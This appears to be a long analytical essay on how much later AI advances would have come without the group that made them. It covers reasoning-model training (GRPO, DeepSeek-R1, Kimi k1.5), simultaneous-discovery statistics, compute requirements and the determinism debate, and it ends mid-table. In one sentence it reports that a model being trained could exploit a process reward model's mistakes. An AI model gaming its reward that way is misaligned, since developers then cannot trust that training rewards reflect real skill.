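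Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers the same question several times, and the computer compares each answer's reward r with those of the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model writes four answers.

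| Working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the sum into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | 408 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Splits the sum, then adds wrongly | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Guesses | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Guesses | 428 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73.

A real update changes billions of weights, but one is enough to show the principle. Let the chance that the model splits the sum be 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is a weight that starts at 0. The chance is then 50 per cent. Raising w slightly increases the logarithm of that chance at a rate of 0.5, and reduces the logarithm of the chance of guessing at the same rate. The update multiplies each rate by the answer's advantage and takes the average:

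(1.73 × 0.5 − 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.29

Adding 0.29 to w raises the chance of splitting the sum to 57 per cent, though real steps are far smaller. The second answer counted against splitting, but the first counted three times as much because correct answers were rarer.

The full method also restrains each update. It maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × KL

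Here ρ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, or 0.57 / 0.50 = 1.14 for the correct answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.2, making that answer more than 1.2 times as likely would bring no further gain. KL measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit, in the first stage of R1's training because a low value stopped the model from learning from many tokens.

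DeepSeek took 16 answers to each question. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question once in ten tries has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16, but a model that solves it once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6 per cent chance. The method therefore works only after pretraining has produced a model that sometimes succeeds. Several companies reached that point around the same time, which is one reason to expect their reasoning models to appear close together.

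DeepSeek first tried the method without any human examples of good reasoning. It tested the resulting model, R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Its written reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

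Reasoning at length was more useful than making repeated short attempts. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent on the same test with one attempt, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score only to 13.4 per cent. GPT-4o's attempts were independent, so it could not use one to correct a mistake in another.

### From STaR to o1 and its followers

The main ingredients were public before o1. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, in which a model writes out working for many questions, trains on the working that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. DeepSeek introduced its group method in a February 2024 paper on mathematics. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Tülu 3 on 21 November 2024. Tülu 3 also replaced a learned judge of answers with a program that checks them. It came out ten weeks after o1-preview, so it wasn't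 a forerunner, and it didn't produce the very long working of the new models.

Researchers who train computers to prove theorems recognised the approach at once. On the day o1-preview came out, van Doorn (2024) started an online discussion of it, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, in which Jason Rute replied that it was very reminiscent of the methods that already worked for formal proofs, which combine search with reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview with three of o1's developers, calls combining language models with reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. OpenAI was the first to show a general version that worked well.

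| Release date | Model | Developer | AIME 2024 score with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 44.6% |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | About the level of o1-preview |
| Late November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50.0% |
| December 2024 | o1, full version | OpenAI | 79.2% |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | – |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79.8% |
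| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 77.5% |

The first competitor therefore followed OpenAI after ten weeks. DeepSeek (2024) announced that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on AIME and another mathematics test. But in September OpenAI had also reported a score of 74.4 per cent on AIME for the full o1, then unreleased, and DeepSeek took just over four months to match that with R1. Even that gap understates OpenAI's lead. *o1* (2024), a fact sheet on LifeArchitect.ai, estimates that OpenAI trained the model between February and June 2024, which would put R1's release about seven months after o1's training ended.

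### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two separate Chinese companies, released R1 and Kimi k1.5 respectively in January 2025. News reports differ on which came first. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* dates Kimi k1.5 to 19 January, while The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) reports that it followed R1. Either way, neither company had time to use the other's paper.

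The two methods were similar. Both companies rewarded correct final answers and let the model find its own way of reaching them. Both compared each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, although Moonshot derived its formula differently and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Using the group average removed the need for a value model, a second network that predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out.

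Both companies also did without process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, two more complicated techniques that many researchers had expected to need. A process reward model scores every step of the working. DeepSeek tried one and found that steps were hard to define and hard to check, and that the model being trained could easily exploit the scorer's mistakes. Monte Carlo tree search explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the most promising, as DeepMind's Go programs did. DeepSeek tried this too, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the company couldn't train a good enough value model to guide the search. Moonshot reported that k1.5 needed neither technique.

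R1 and Kimi k1.5 differed mainly in the training stages around reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that DeepSeek then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers, adding rewards for general helpfulness only after the model could reason reliably. Moonshot also began with examples of long reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a comparison of the two systems, Moonshot found that the resulting answers were accurate but took a lot of computation to generate, so it added a second round of reinforcement learning to shorten them. Kimi k1.5 could also reason about images, which R1 could not.

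On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and k1.5 scored 77.5 per cent. Developers usually test on both of the year's exams, 30 questions in total, so the gap is less than one question. R1 and k1.5 are as close in method and result as the three versions of flow matching.

If DeepSeek had not existed, Moonshot's paper would have made nearly the same recipe public on the same day. Uptake might still have been slower, because Moonshot did not release k1.5's weights, while DeepSeek let anyone download and reuse R1's weights and six smaller models trained on its output.

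### Independent of each other, but not of OpenAI

R1 and k1.5 may be independent of each other, but not of o1. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, OpenAI told every competitor that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning had succeeded. The announcement included examples of this reasoning and two charts. One showed accuracy on AIME rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute used for each answer. Compute was on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling added a roughly similar amount to the score.

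OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Outsiders proposed several explanations of how o1 worked, some involving tree search. DeepSeek's failed attempts show that its researchers had to find a workable method themselves.

Some American officials suspected a more direct form of dependence. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek's own results show that distilling a good reasoning model can be much more effective than repeating the reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model that it trained on R1's output scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that it trained by reinforcement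 learning alone scored 47.0 per cent.

DeepSeek denies deliberately training its base model on OpenAI's output, but acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It collected those pages no later than July 2024, before o1 was public. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researcher Tunstall says he can't be completely sure that R1 used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggest DeepSeek's method didn't need them. On this evidence, DeepSeek probably found its own method, though it knew that one existed.

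The other followers disclosed less. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called Alibaba's model "clearly inspired" by OpenAI's work, and Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 'reasoning' AI model*, wrote that Google's model used techniques that o1 pioneered. Both are journalists who were judging the finished products. Google's *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* says only that the company trained its model to break a prompt into a series of steps.

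### What the followers were doing before September 2024

The best evidence of independence would be work that a team had started before o1. Google has the strongest claim. In July 2024 its AlphaProof system, which used reinforcement learning to find computer-checked proofs, helped it reach silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In August researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, published a study of how to get better answers by using more compute on each question. On 19 September, a week after o1-preview, another Google DeepMind team published a way to use reinforcement learning to train models to correct their own mistakes. The team had almost certainly started that work before o1-preview's release.

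DeepSeek had its group method by February 2024. Its R1 paper reports an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran this experiment before o1 came out or ran it later on an older model. Either way, the method worked on a model that couldn't have learned from o1's output.

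Flood Sung, who worked on Moonshot's k1.5, wrote in January 2025 that one of the company's founders had found more than a year earlier that a small model became much better at arithmetic when it wrote out its steps at length. Moonshot gave the finding little priority, mainly because long answers cost so much to generate. After o1 it moved quickly and announced k0-math, a mathematical reasoning model, in mid-November 2024, a few days before DeepSeek's preview.

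September 2024 is not an exact dividing line, however, because Reuters had already reported on an OpenAI reasoning project, known as Q* in November 2023 and as Strawberry in July 2024. Competitors who read those reports had reason to think that OpenAI had found a promising approach, but not that it had succeeded.

### Why it helps to know that something is possible

Knowing that a result is possible changes how a team interprets failure. Suppose researchers give an approach a 30 per cent chance of being workable, and if it is, each serious attempt has a one in three chance of success. After three failures, the probability that it is workable falls to

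0.3 × (2/3)³ / (0.3 × (2/3)³ + 0.7) = 11 per cent

The next attempt then has only about a 4 per cent chance of success, and a sensible manager might stop there. A team that has seen somebody else succeed is 100 per cent sure from the start that success is possible, and failures don't change that. After three of them, its next attempt still has a 33 per cent chance, so it concludes that something is wrong with its set-up and changes the set-up.

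DeepSeek's experience was of this kind. Guo and colleagues began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which "consistently failed" to improve meaningfully on AIME and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The team then moved on to models of 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters, which improved substantially. A team that didn't know about o1 could reasonably have decided after the first failures that reinforcement learning from final answers didn't work. DeepSeek doesn't date these experiments, so we can't tell whether o1 was its reason for continuing.

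OpenAI's charts also made the spending easier to justify, as the scaling laws had for pretraining. They indicated that more compute would keep improving results, at least over the range OpenAI had tested. Doubt was probably a bigger obstacle than money, because the cost was small for a company that already had a strong base model. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and leaving out the base model and failed experiments. That is about a seventeenth of Gwern's estimate for GPT-3.

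The ten weeks between o1-preview and DeepSeek's preview are therefore a follower lag, and the counterfactual delay would have been longer.

### Equal scores at the 2025 olympiad

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same result again in July 2025. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each and requires full written proofs. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini Deep Think model. Both systems worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. In 2024, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google's entry, which took up to three days on some of them.

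Neither company could have copied the other in two days, but this is weak evidence that they made the same invention. OpenAI credited new techniques in reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. Google described a system that explores several lines of argument at once. Neither published enough detail for outsiders to compare the methods.

The exact tie is also less significant than it seems, because any system that could solve the first five problems but not the sixth would have scored 35. Both systems did this, and nearly all the students failed the sixth problem too. The dates were close because the olympiad takes place once a year, much as a shared conference deadline may have brought the flow-matching papers out together. The tie shows that by mid-2025 two companies had systems of similar ability on such problems, and that the absence of either one would not have delayed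 a gold-medal score.

### The delay without o1

If OpenAI had neither released o1 nor published its results, another developer would probably have shown a comparable reasoning model three to eighteen months later, most likely after about nine. The delay could have been as short as three months if Google or DeepSeek was already close. That is slightly longer than the ten weeks DeepSeek took to follow o1, since teams would hardly have moved faster without o1's example than with it. The delay could have reached eighteen months if early failures like DeepSeek's had put several teams off and companies like Moonshot had kept treating long answers as too expensive. A much longer delay seems unlikely, because base models were improving quickly, checking answers by program took little computing power, and the Allen Institute was already training models with such checks by November 2024.

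## What the cases share, and what data on AI research show

The six case histories cover nine advances. The table shows how close the nearest rival was, whether the rival worked independently and made the same thing, and what was in short supply. The last column gives estimates, based on judgement rather than measurement, of how much later each advance would have come without the group that made it.

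| Advance | Gap to nearest rival | Independent? | Same invention? | What was scarce | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in neural networks | Under a year (Parker, LeCun); Werbos published three years earlier | Probably | Nearly | Conviction | 1–4 years in adoption, probably 2 |
| ImageNet | No known rival | – | – | The idea, and willingness to pay for labels | 2–5 years |
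| AlexNet | About a year (Swiss group) | No | Similar design, narrower tasks | Data and conviction | 6 months–3 years, probably 1 year |
| Residual networks | 7 months (highway networks) | Partly | In outline | Hardware for full-scale tests | 6 months–2 years |
| Variational autoencoder | About 1 month | Yes | Yes | Awareness of some old mathematics | At most 2 months |
| Flow matching | About 1 month | Yes | Yes | Very little after 2020 | At most 2 months |
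| Transformer | 1 month (Facebook's model) | Probably | No, a substitute | The idea and engineering skill | 6 months–3 years, probably 18 months |
| GPT-3 | 11 months (Huawei's PanGu-α) | No | Yes | Conviction, and so money | 1–3 years, probably 2 |
| Reasoning models | 10 weeks (DeepSeek's preview) | No | Similar results | Confidence that the method would work | 3–18 months, probably 9 |

### Why some delays are short

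A small gap between two inventions suggests a short delay only if the rival worked independently and made the same thing. Facebook's translation model came out a month before the transformer but lacked self-attention, so the estimated delay is 18 times the gap. DeepSeek released its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's, but it already knew that such a model was possible.

The variational autoencoder and flow matching had the shortest delays. In both cases, many researchers had read the same recent papers and already wanted a solution to the problem, and anyone with an ordinary research budget could test one. An affordable test did not by itself ensure a short delay. Backpropagation was also fairly inexpensive to try, but the people who knew of it expected it to get stuck in local minima. The transformer's early versions were no better than the leading recurrent design, and a less persistent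 team might have stopped there.

The delays are longest where somebody had to commit a lot of labour or money before anyone could show the result would be worth it. Li's colleagues doubted that image recognition would benefit from millions of labelled pictures. OpenAI's rivals could afford to build GPT-3 but didn't expect it to be worth the cost.

Conviction appears often in the table partly because people remember confident bets that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. Hinton's conviction about his Boltzmann machine, for example, kept him away from backpropagation for more than a year. A field where everyone backed unpopular ideas would also waste a lot of effort, so the rivals' caution may have been reasonable at the time.

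### Pooling the independent gaps

If discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, several gaps give a better estimate of the average wait than one gap does. Only three of the nine advances have a usable gap, which must be between independent inventors of the same thing. The variational autoencoder and flow matching each have a gap of about one month between the first group and the second. For backpropagation in neural networks, the gap is about three years, from Werbos's 1982 paper to the publications of 1985.

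The best estimate of the average wait is the average of the gaps. If n gaps add up to S, a 90 per cent confidence range runs from 2S/b to 2S/a, where a and b are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom.

| Gaps in the pool | Estimated average wait | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder and flow matching | 1 month | Under 2 weeks to 6 months |
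| The same two and backpropagation | 13 months | 6 months to nearly 4 years |

These results are only illustrative. Adding one case multiplies the estimate by thirteen and casts doubt on the model's assumption that all three advances had the same average wait. Under that assumption, the chance that a single gap would make up at least 36 of the 38 months is about 0.8 per cent. Discovery rates probably differ greatly between advances, so there may be no single rate of AI discovery to estimate.

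The choice of cases also biases the result. Suppose that half of all advances solve crowded problems, where the average wait for a second inventor is two months, and half solve neglected ones, where it is five years. The overall average is 31 months. A historian who lists only advances that a second inventor reached within a year will include nearly all the crowded problems but only 18 per cent of the neglected ones. The average wait on that list will be about two and a half months, a twelfth of the true average.

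The same bias affects the nine advances in the table. The variational autoencoder and flow matching are well-known examples because their inventors published so close together. The other six advances outside the pool have no usable gap, because no independent rival is known to have completed the same thing. The average delay for these six is about 20 months, using the most likely delay for each, or the middle of the range where there is no most likely figure.

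### Are simultaneous discoveries rare in AI?

Studying a whole field avoids relying on famous cases. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) looked for simultaneous discoveries among all 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences. Huang concludes that they are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics.

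Huang used a measure that Kim and colleagues had tested on papers from across science before they used it to look for simultaneous discoveries in physics. A program follows random chains of citations and learns two lists of numbers for each paper. One describes the earlier work the paper drew on. The other, called the future vector, describes how later papers use it. The similarity of two future vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Huang began with pairs of papers from the same year whose similarity was at least 0.9, then applied several filters.

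| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and similarity of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers belong to an identified topic | 162 |
| Both papers belong to the same topic | 4 |

The citation filter removed nearly all the original pairs because most had matched by chance in sparse data. One of the two most similar pairs matched a paper on networks with a paper on regression. Even among the 162 candidates, 158 were pairs of papers on different topics, so few are likely to be the same discovery.

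Huang then applied a separate test, which a pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cited its partner. Of the 162 candidate pairs, 115 passed, but only one of the 80 most similar pairs was on a single topic. One paper in that pair is about the measurements that decide whether a robot can fit objects together, and the other presents a benchmark for safe manipulation by robot hands. Judging by their titles, these are not the same discovery either.

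Huang's test can also reject real multiples. Two groups that discover something at the same time often cite each other to say so, as the flow-matching groups did. All three of their papers appeared at ICLR in 2023, and in each pair at least one paper cites the other, so every pair would fail the test. In the physics study, Kim and colleagues instead treated this kind of link as evidence of a multiple, recognising 34 papers as independent discoveries because each acknowledged its counterpart in its text or citations.

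Several other kinds of multiple are invisible to the study:

- It counts only citations between ICLR papers, so it misses any pair in which one group published elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, for example, did not come out through a conference.
- About 23 per cent of the submissions had no match in the citation database. Many of these were rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere, and reviewers may have rejected some because another group had published the same result first.
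- A third of all submissions belonged to no identified topic, so the topic filter removed any pair that included one.

Another problem with the comparison with physics is that Kim and colleagues give no rate for physics as a whole. They report only a hand check, in which 80 per cent of the papers counted as simultaneous discoveries. In Huang's study, 76 per cent of the 80 most similar pairs passed the citation test. These figures come from different procedures, but they don't suggest a tenfold difference.

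Huang suggests that AI researchers post their papers online so early that rivals read and cite them instead of finishing the same work. If so, the count of simultaneous discoveries could be low even if many groups were close behind. It would reflect how quickly results spread in AI, and couldn't be used to estimate how much later someone else would have made the same discovery.

### Shared problems and different approaches

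Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, offer a more useful estimate, although they were studying something else. They collected more than 11,000 papers from January to August 2026 in four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and models that predict how an environment will change. One language model summarised each paper's problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another compared each summary with those of the five most similar papers.

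Depending on the area, 19 to 28 per cent of the papers addressed the same problem as at least one other paper in the set, but only 4 to 7 per cent proposed the same approach. That lower share is close to the 5 per cent of protein structures on which two teams raced, so it does not suggest that parallel work is unusually rare in AI. However, Zhong and colleagues did not check whether the papers were independent, and two approaches can look alike in a summary but differ in important details.

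The contrast between problems and approaches fits the case histories. Google and Facebook both wanted a translation system that could train on all the words in a sentence at once, but Google chose attention and Facebook chose convolution. Counting the groups working on a problem therefore overstates how many would have produced a particular solution. Whether that matters depends on how well the alternatives would have worked.

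Zhong and colleagues' main experiment tested whether any reader of the earlier papers could have found the next ideas. They gave six language models access to the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with papers from 2026. On average, the models' score for matching the ideas in those papers was only 18 per cent of the score the papers got when compared with one another. The two models trained before 2026, which could not have seen those papers, did somewhat better, at about 26 per cent. In the field of machine learning systems, one of these two matched the problem in up to 12 per cent of the papers but the approach in no more than 1.3 per cent. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only a little.

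These results somewhat support the view that the literature doesn't determine the next approach, but the models were weaker than human researchers. Reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI gave the proposals a much lower chance of success than the papers. The experiment also left out the leading companies' strongest models. An idea that these six models missed could still have been obvious to several experts.

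A looser test gave a more favourable result. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 proposals from the abstract of each of 30 papers presented at a 2025 conference. Of the 3,000 proposals, 407 (nearly 14 per cent) contained at least one contribution that was absent from the most similar earlier papers but present in papers published after March 2026. The model's training had ended in January, so it could not have copied those papers.

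This suggests that some next steps are easy to see once an influential paper is out, much as three groups saw flow matching after the diffusion papers of 2020. But at least 50 later papers cited each of the 30 starting papers, so many people were already following up on them. A proposal also counted even if only one of its contributions matched, and a second language model judged the matches. The experiment provides little evidence about ideas that don't follow from a popular paper, such as ImageNet.

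### Removing a concept from the literature

Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing ideas from the record in *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*, although their result is less relevant than it sounds. They represented papers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then sorted the points into ten concepts. They deleted all the papers on one concept, measured how much the arrangement of the others changed, and compared the change before and after a chosen year.

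In the machine learning literature from 2005 to 2018, deleting deep learning had the largest effect of the ten concepts. In a set that ran to 2023, attention came fourth. Both concepts ranked anywhere from first to fifth across five programs for converting text to points. The method also placed attention's turning point in 2012, two years before Bahdanau and his colleagues introduced selection by content.

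Ntounis and colleagues say that they measure when an idea reorganises a field, not when somebody invents it. Deleting papers also doesn't reveal what other people would have written instead, so a large effect shows that an idea was influential but not how long a replacement would have taken.

### Two changes behind most of the efficiency gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues asked which improvements in language models mattered most. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach the same performance. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

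Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than half, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

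They then extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each share is the logarithm of that gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72 per cent. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 per cent.

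Someone who thinks progress was inevitable can point out that dozens of other inventions contributed little, so progress would have been much the same without any one of them. Much of the measured progress also needed no new invention. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with modern sparse transformers, whose efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. On this reading, progress depended on somebody continuing to buy more chips, which several companies could do.

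The same figures help someone who thinks that progress depended on particular groups. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came from a design that one team at Google put together. A developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed 352 times the compute to keep up. At 4.1-fold growth a year, that is

ln 352 / ln 4.1 = 4.2 years

behind. The corresponding figure for the Chinchilla correction is about 11 months.

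Four years is much too long an estimate of the delay without Google's team, because it assumes nobody would have found anything better than an LSTM by 2023. Facebook's convolutional model needed only about three to seven times as much compute as a transformer in 2017, or 9 to 17 months of growth. That gap might also have widened with scale, but other researchers would have had years to improve the design. The efficiency figures measure how much compute a good replacement for the LSTM saved, not how soon somebody else would have found one.

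The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Baidu researchers concluded in 2017 that better designs lower the error curve without making it steeper, though for word prediction they compared only recurrent networks. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, which may exaggerate the difference between them. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the difference in slope 25 per cent larger or smaller and found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their reconstruction stops in 2023 and leaves out better training data and reinforcement learning.

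A benefit that grows with scale is also harder to discover. A group that can run only small experiments may see a modest improvement and move on, or may even see worse results. Fewer groups may therefore be able to recognise such an advance than to think of it.

### How many groups could afford the experiments

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading models with downloadable weights. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.)

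About half of the innovations needed no more compute than the training of GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues consider the changes introduced in the transformer paper and the Chinchilla study the most important, and far more groups could have made the first than the second. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or five and a half days at full speed on one machine with eight GPUs. Many universities could have afforded that. The Chinchilla study took about 10²³ operations, about 2,600 times as many as the transformer experiments and a third as many as GPT-3's training. Only a handful of organisations could have run it in 2022.

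The total number of operations can understate the hardware a group needs. A quarter of the innovations used negligibly few operations, but several of these were methods for dividing training among many chips, which nobody can test properly without the chips. One used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in their papers. The full search used more compute, because it included failures and early attempts, such as the many combinations the transformer team tried. But a group with less compute might have used less to reach the same result. Companies developed 29 of the 36 innovations and universities seven, though companies tend to adopt and cite their own work.

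Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost of making such a discovery nearly doubled each year. If compute use keeps growing at that rate, the typical innovation of this kind will need about 10²⁴ operations in 2028, three times as many as GPT-3's training run. Unless research budgets grow as quickly as costs, fewer groups will be able to make each discovery, and the short gaps of 2013 and 2022 will become less reliable for estimating how soon a rival would make the same discovery.

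## Would removing a laboratory have delayed AGI?

The estimates so far cover how soon somebody else would have made a particular advance. They don't measure how much later AGI would come without a particular laboratory, because a laboratory also trains people who later join its rivals, buys chips and persuades investors that a goal is worth funding. Some laboratories exist only because an earlier one did.

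### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues make an especially strong claim of inevitability in their October 2025 essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose. Each invention needs earlier ones, as the telescope needed ground lenses, and they think it follows quickly once those exist.

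Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Besides the aluminium process, they cite the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran in March 1937 and Frank Whittle in Britain in April. They also cite the telephone, for which lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876. The rest comes from civilisations that had no contact. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, but both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

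Inventions made independently by separate civilisations are poor evidence of how long removing a laboratory would have delayed AGI. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it appeared in Mesoamerica, and a gap that long is compatible with any delay that matters for AGI.

For AI, Barnett and colleagues rely on the example of GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the world first had enough computing power to train such a model in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But that two-year gap measures how soon the most willing buyer, OpenAI, used the chips this way. It is weak evidence of how long the next buyer would have taken if OpenAI hadn't existed. The chips that existed in 2020 also belonged to many owners, most of whom wanted them for something else.

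Barnett and colleagues also concede in the essay that barriers can delay a technology, which undermines the last step of the argument. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, and they recommend hastening it because they expect medical cures and great wealth. If a small company can bring the date forward, the date isn't fixed, and removing a large laboratory should push it back.

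### What the critics and the determinists answer

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago agrees that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this determines what people build. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels for transport. The Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

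A determinist can answer that wheels are worth much less without horses or oxen. Drago replies that handcarts and wheelbarrows need no animals. Barnett and colleagues can also answer that they limit their claim about control to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since a determinist can always decide afterwards that a neglected technology wasn't advantageous enough. The objection is fair unless the determinist names the advantage and a deadline beforehand. That would have been hard for GPT-3, because nobody knew what such a model was worth until OpenAI had paid to build one.

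Another critic offers silk as a counterexample. The Chinese farmed silkworms by the fourth millennium BC and kept a near-monopoly for centuries after silk became a major export, although anyone who broke it stood to make a fortune. This shows that a valuable technology can stay in one place for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about invention, because outsiders lacked the domesticated silkworm as well as the knowledge. Movable type is a closer parallel to backpropagation. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but casting type for thousands of characters was expensive, and the method transformed society only where the alphabet was short.

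Drago points to three decisions in AI that a profit-seeking company might not have made. Google published the transformer paper instead of keeping the design to itself. Wealthy donors backed OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Determinists can reply that each decision had a substitute. Facebook had a rival translation design, for example, and Google had its own conversational model ten months before ChatGPT came out. These substitutes make it likely that something similar would have happened, but they don't show that it would have happened as soon.

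Drago concludes that such choices have brought AGI decades closer, citing a tenfold drop since 2020 in experts' forecasts of the time remaining. The drop doesn't establish this, because forecasters also shorten their estimates when they discover that a task is easier than they had thought, which can happen without anyone having changed the date AGI arrives.

Other critics accept much of the determinism but dispute what follows from it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, compares AI with the end of the British Empire. Britain would have lost its colonies sooner or later, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while the partition of India displaced millions of people. The timing of AGI could matter in the same way, because a faster transition leaves less time to prepare. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the absence of human cloning because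 it has been feasible for only about one generation, but a delay of one generation would be enormous for AGI.

### Five advances and their backups

The effect of removing a laboratory depends on who would have replaced it at each step. Suppose AGI needs five advances in a fixed order, and each takes 12 months once the previous one is public, so the fifth comes after 60 months. Laboratories A, B and C make the advances, and D, a slower group, could eventually make any of them. The table shows how many extra months each backup would need.

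| Advance | Made by | First backup | Second backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, 2 months | D, 6 months |
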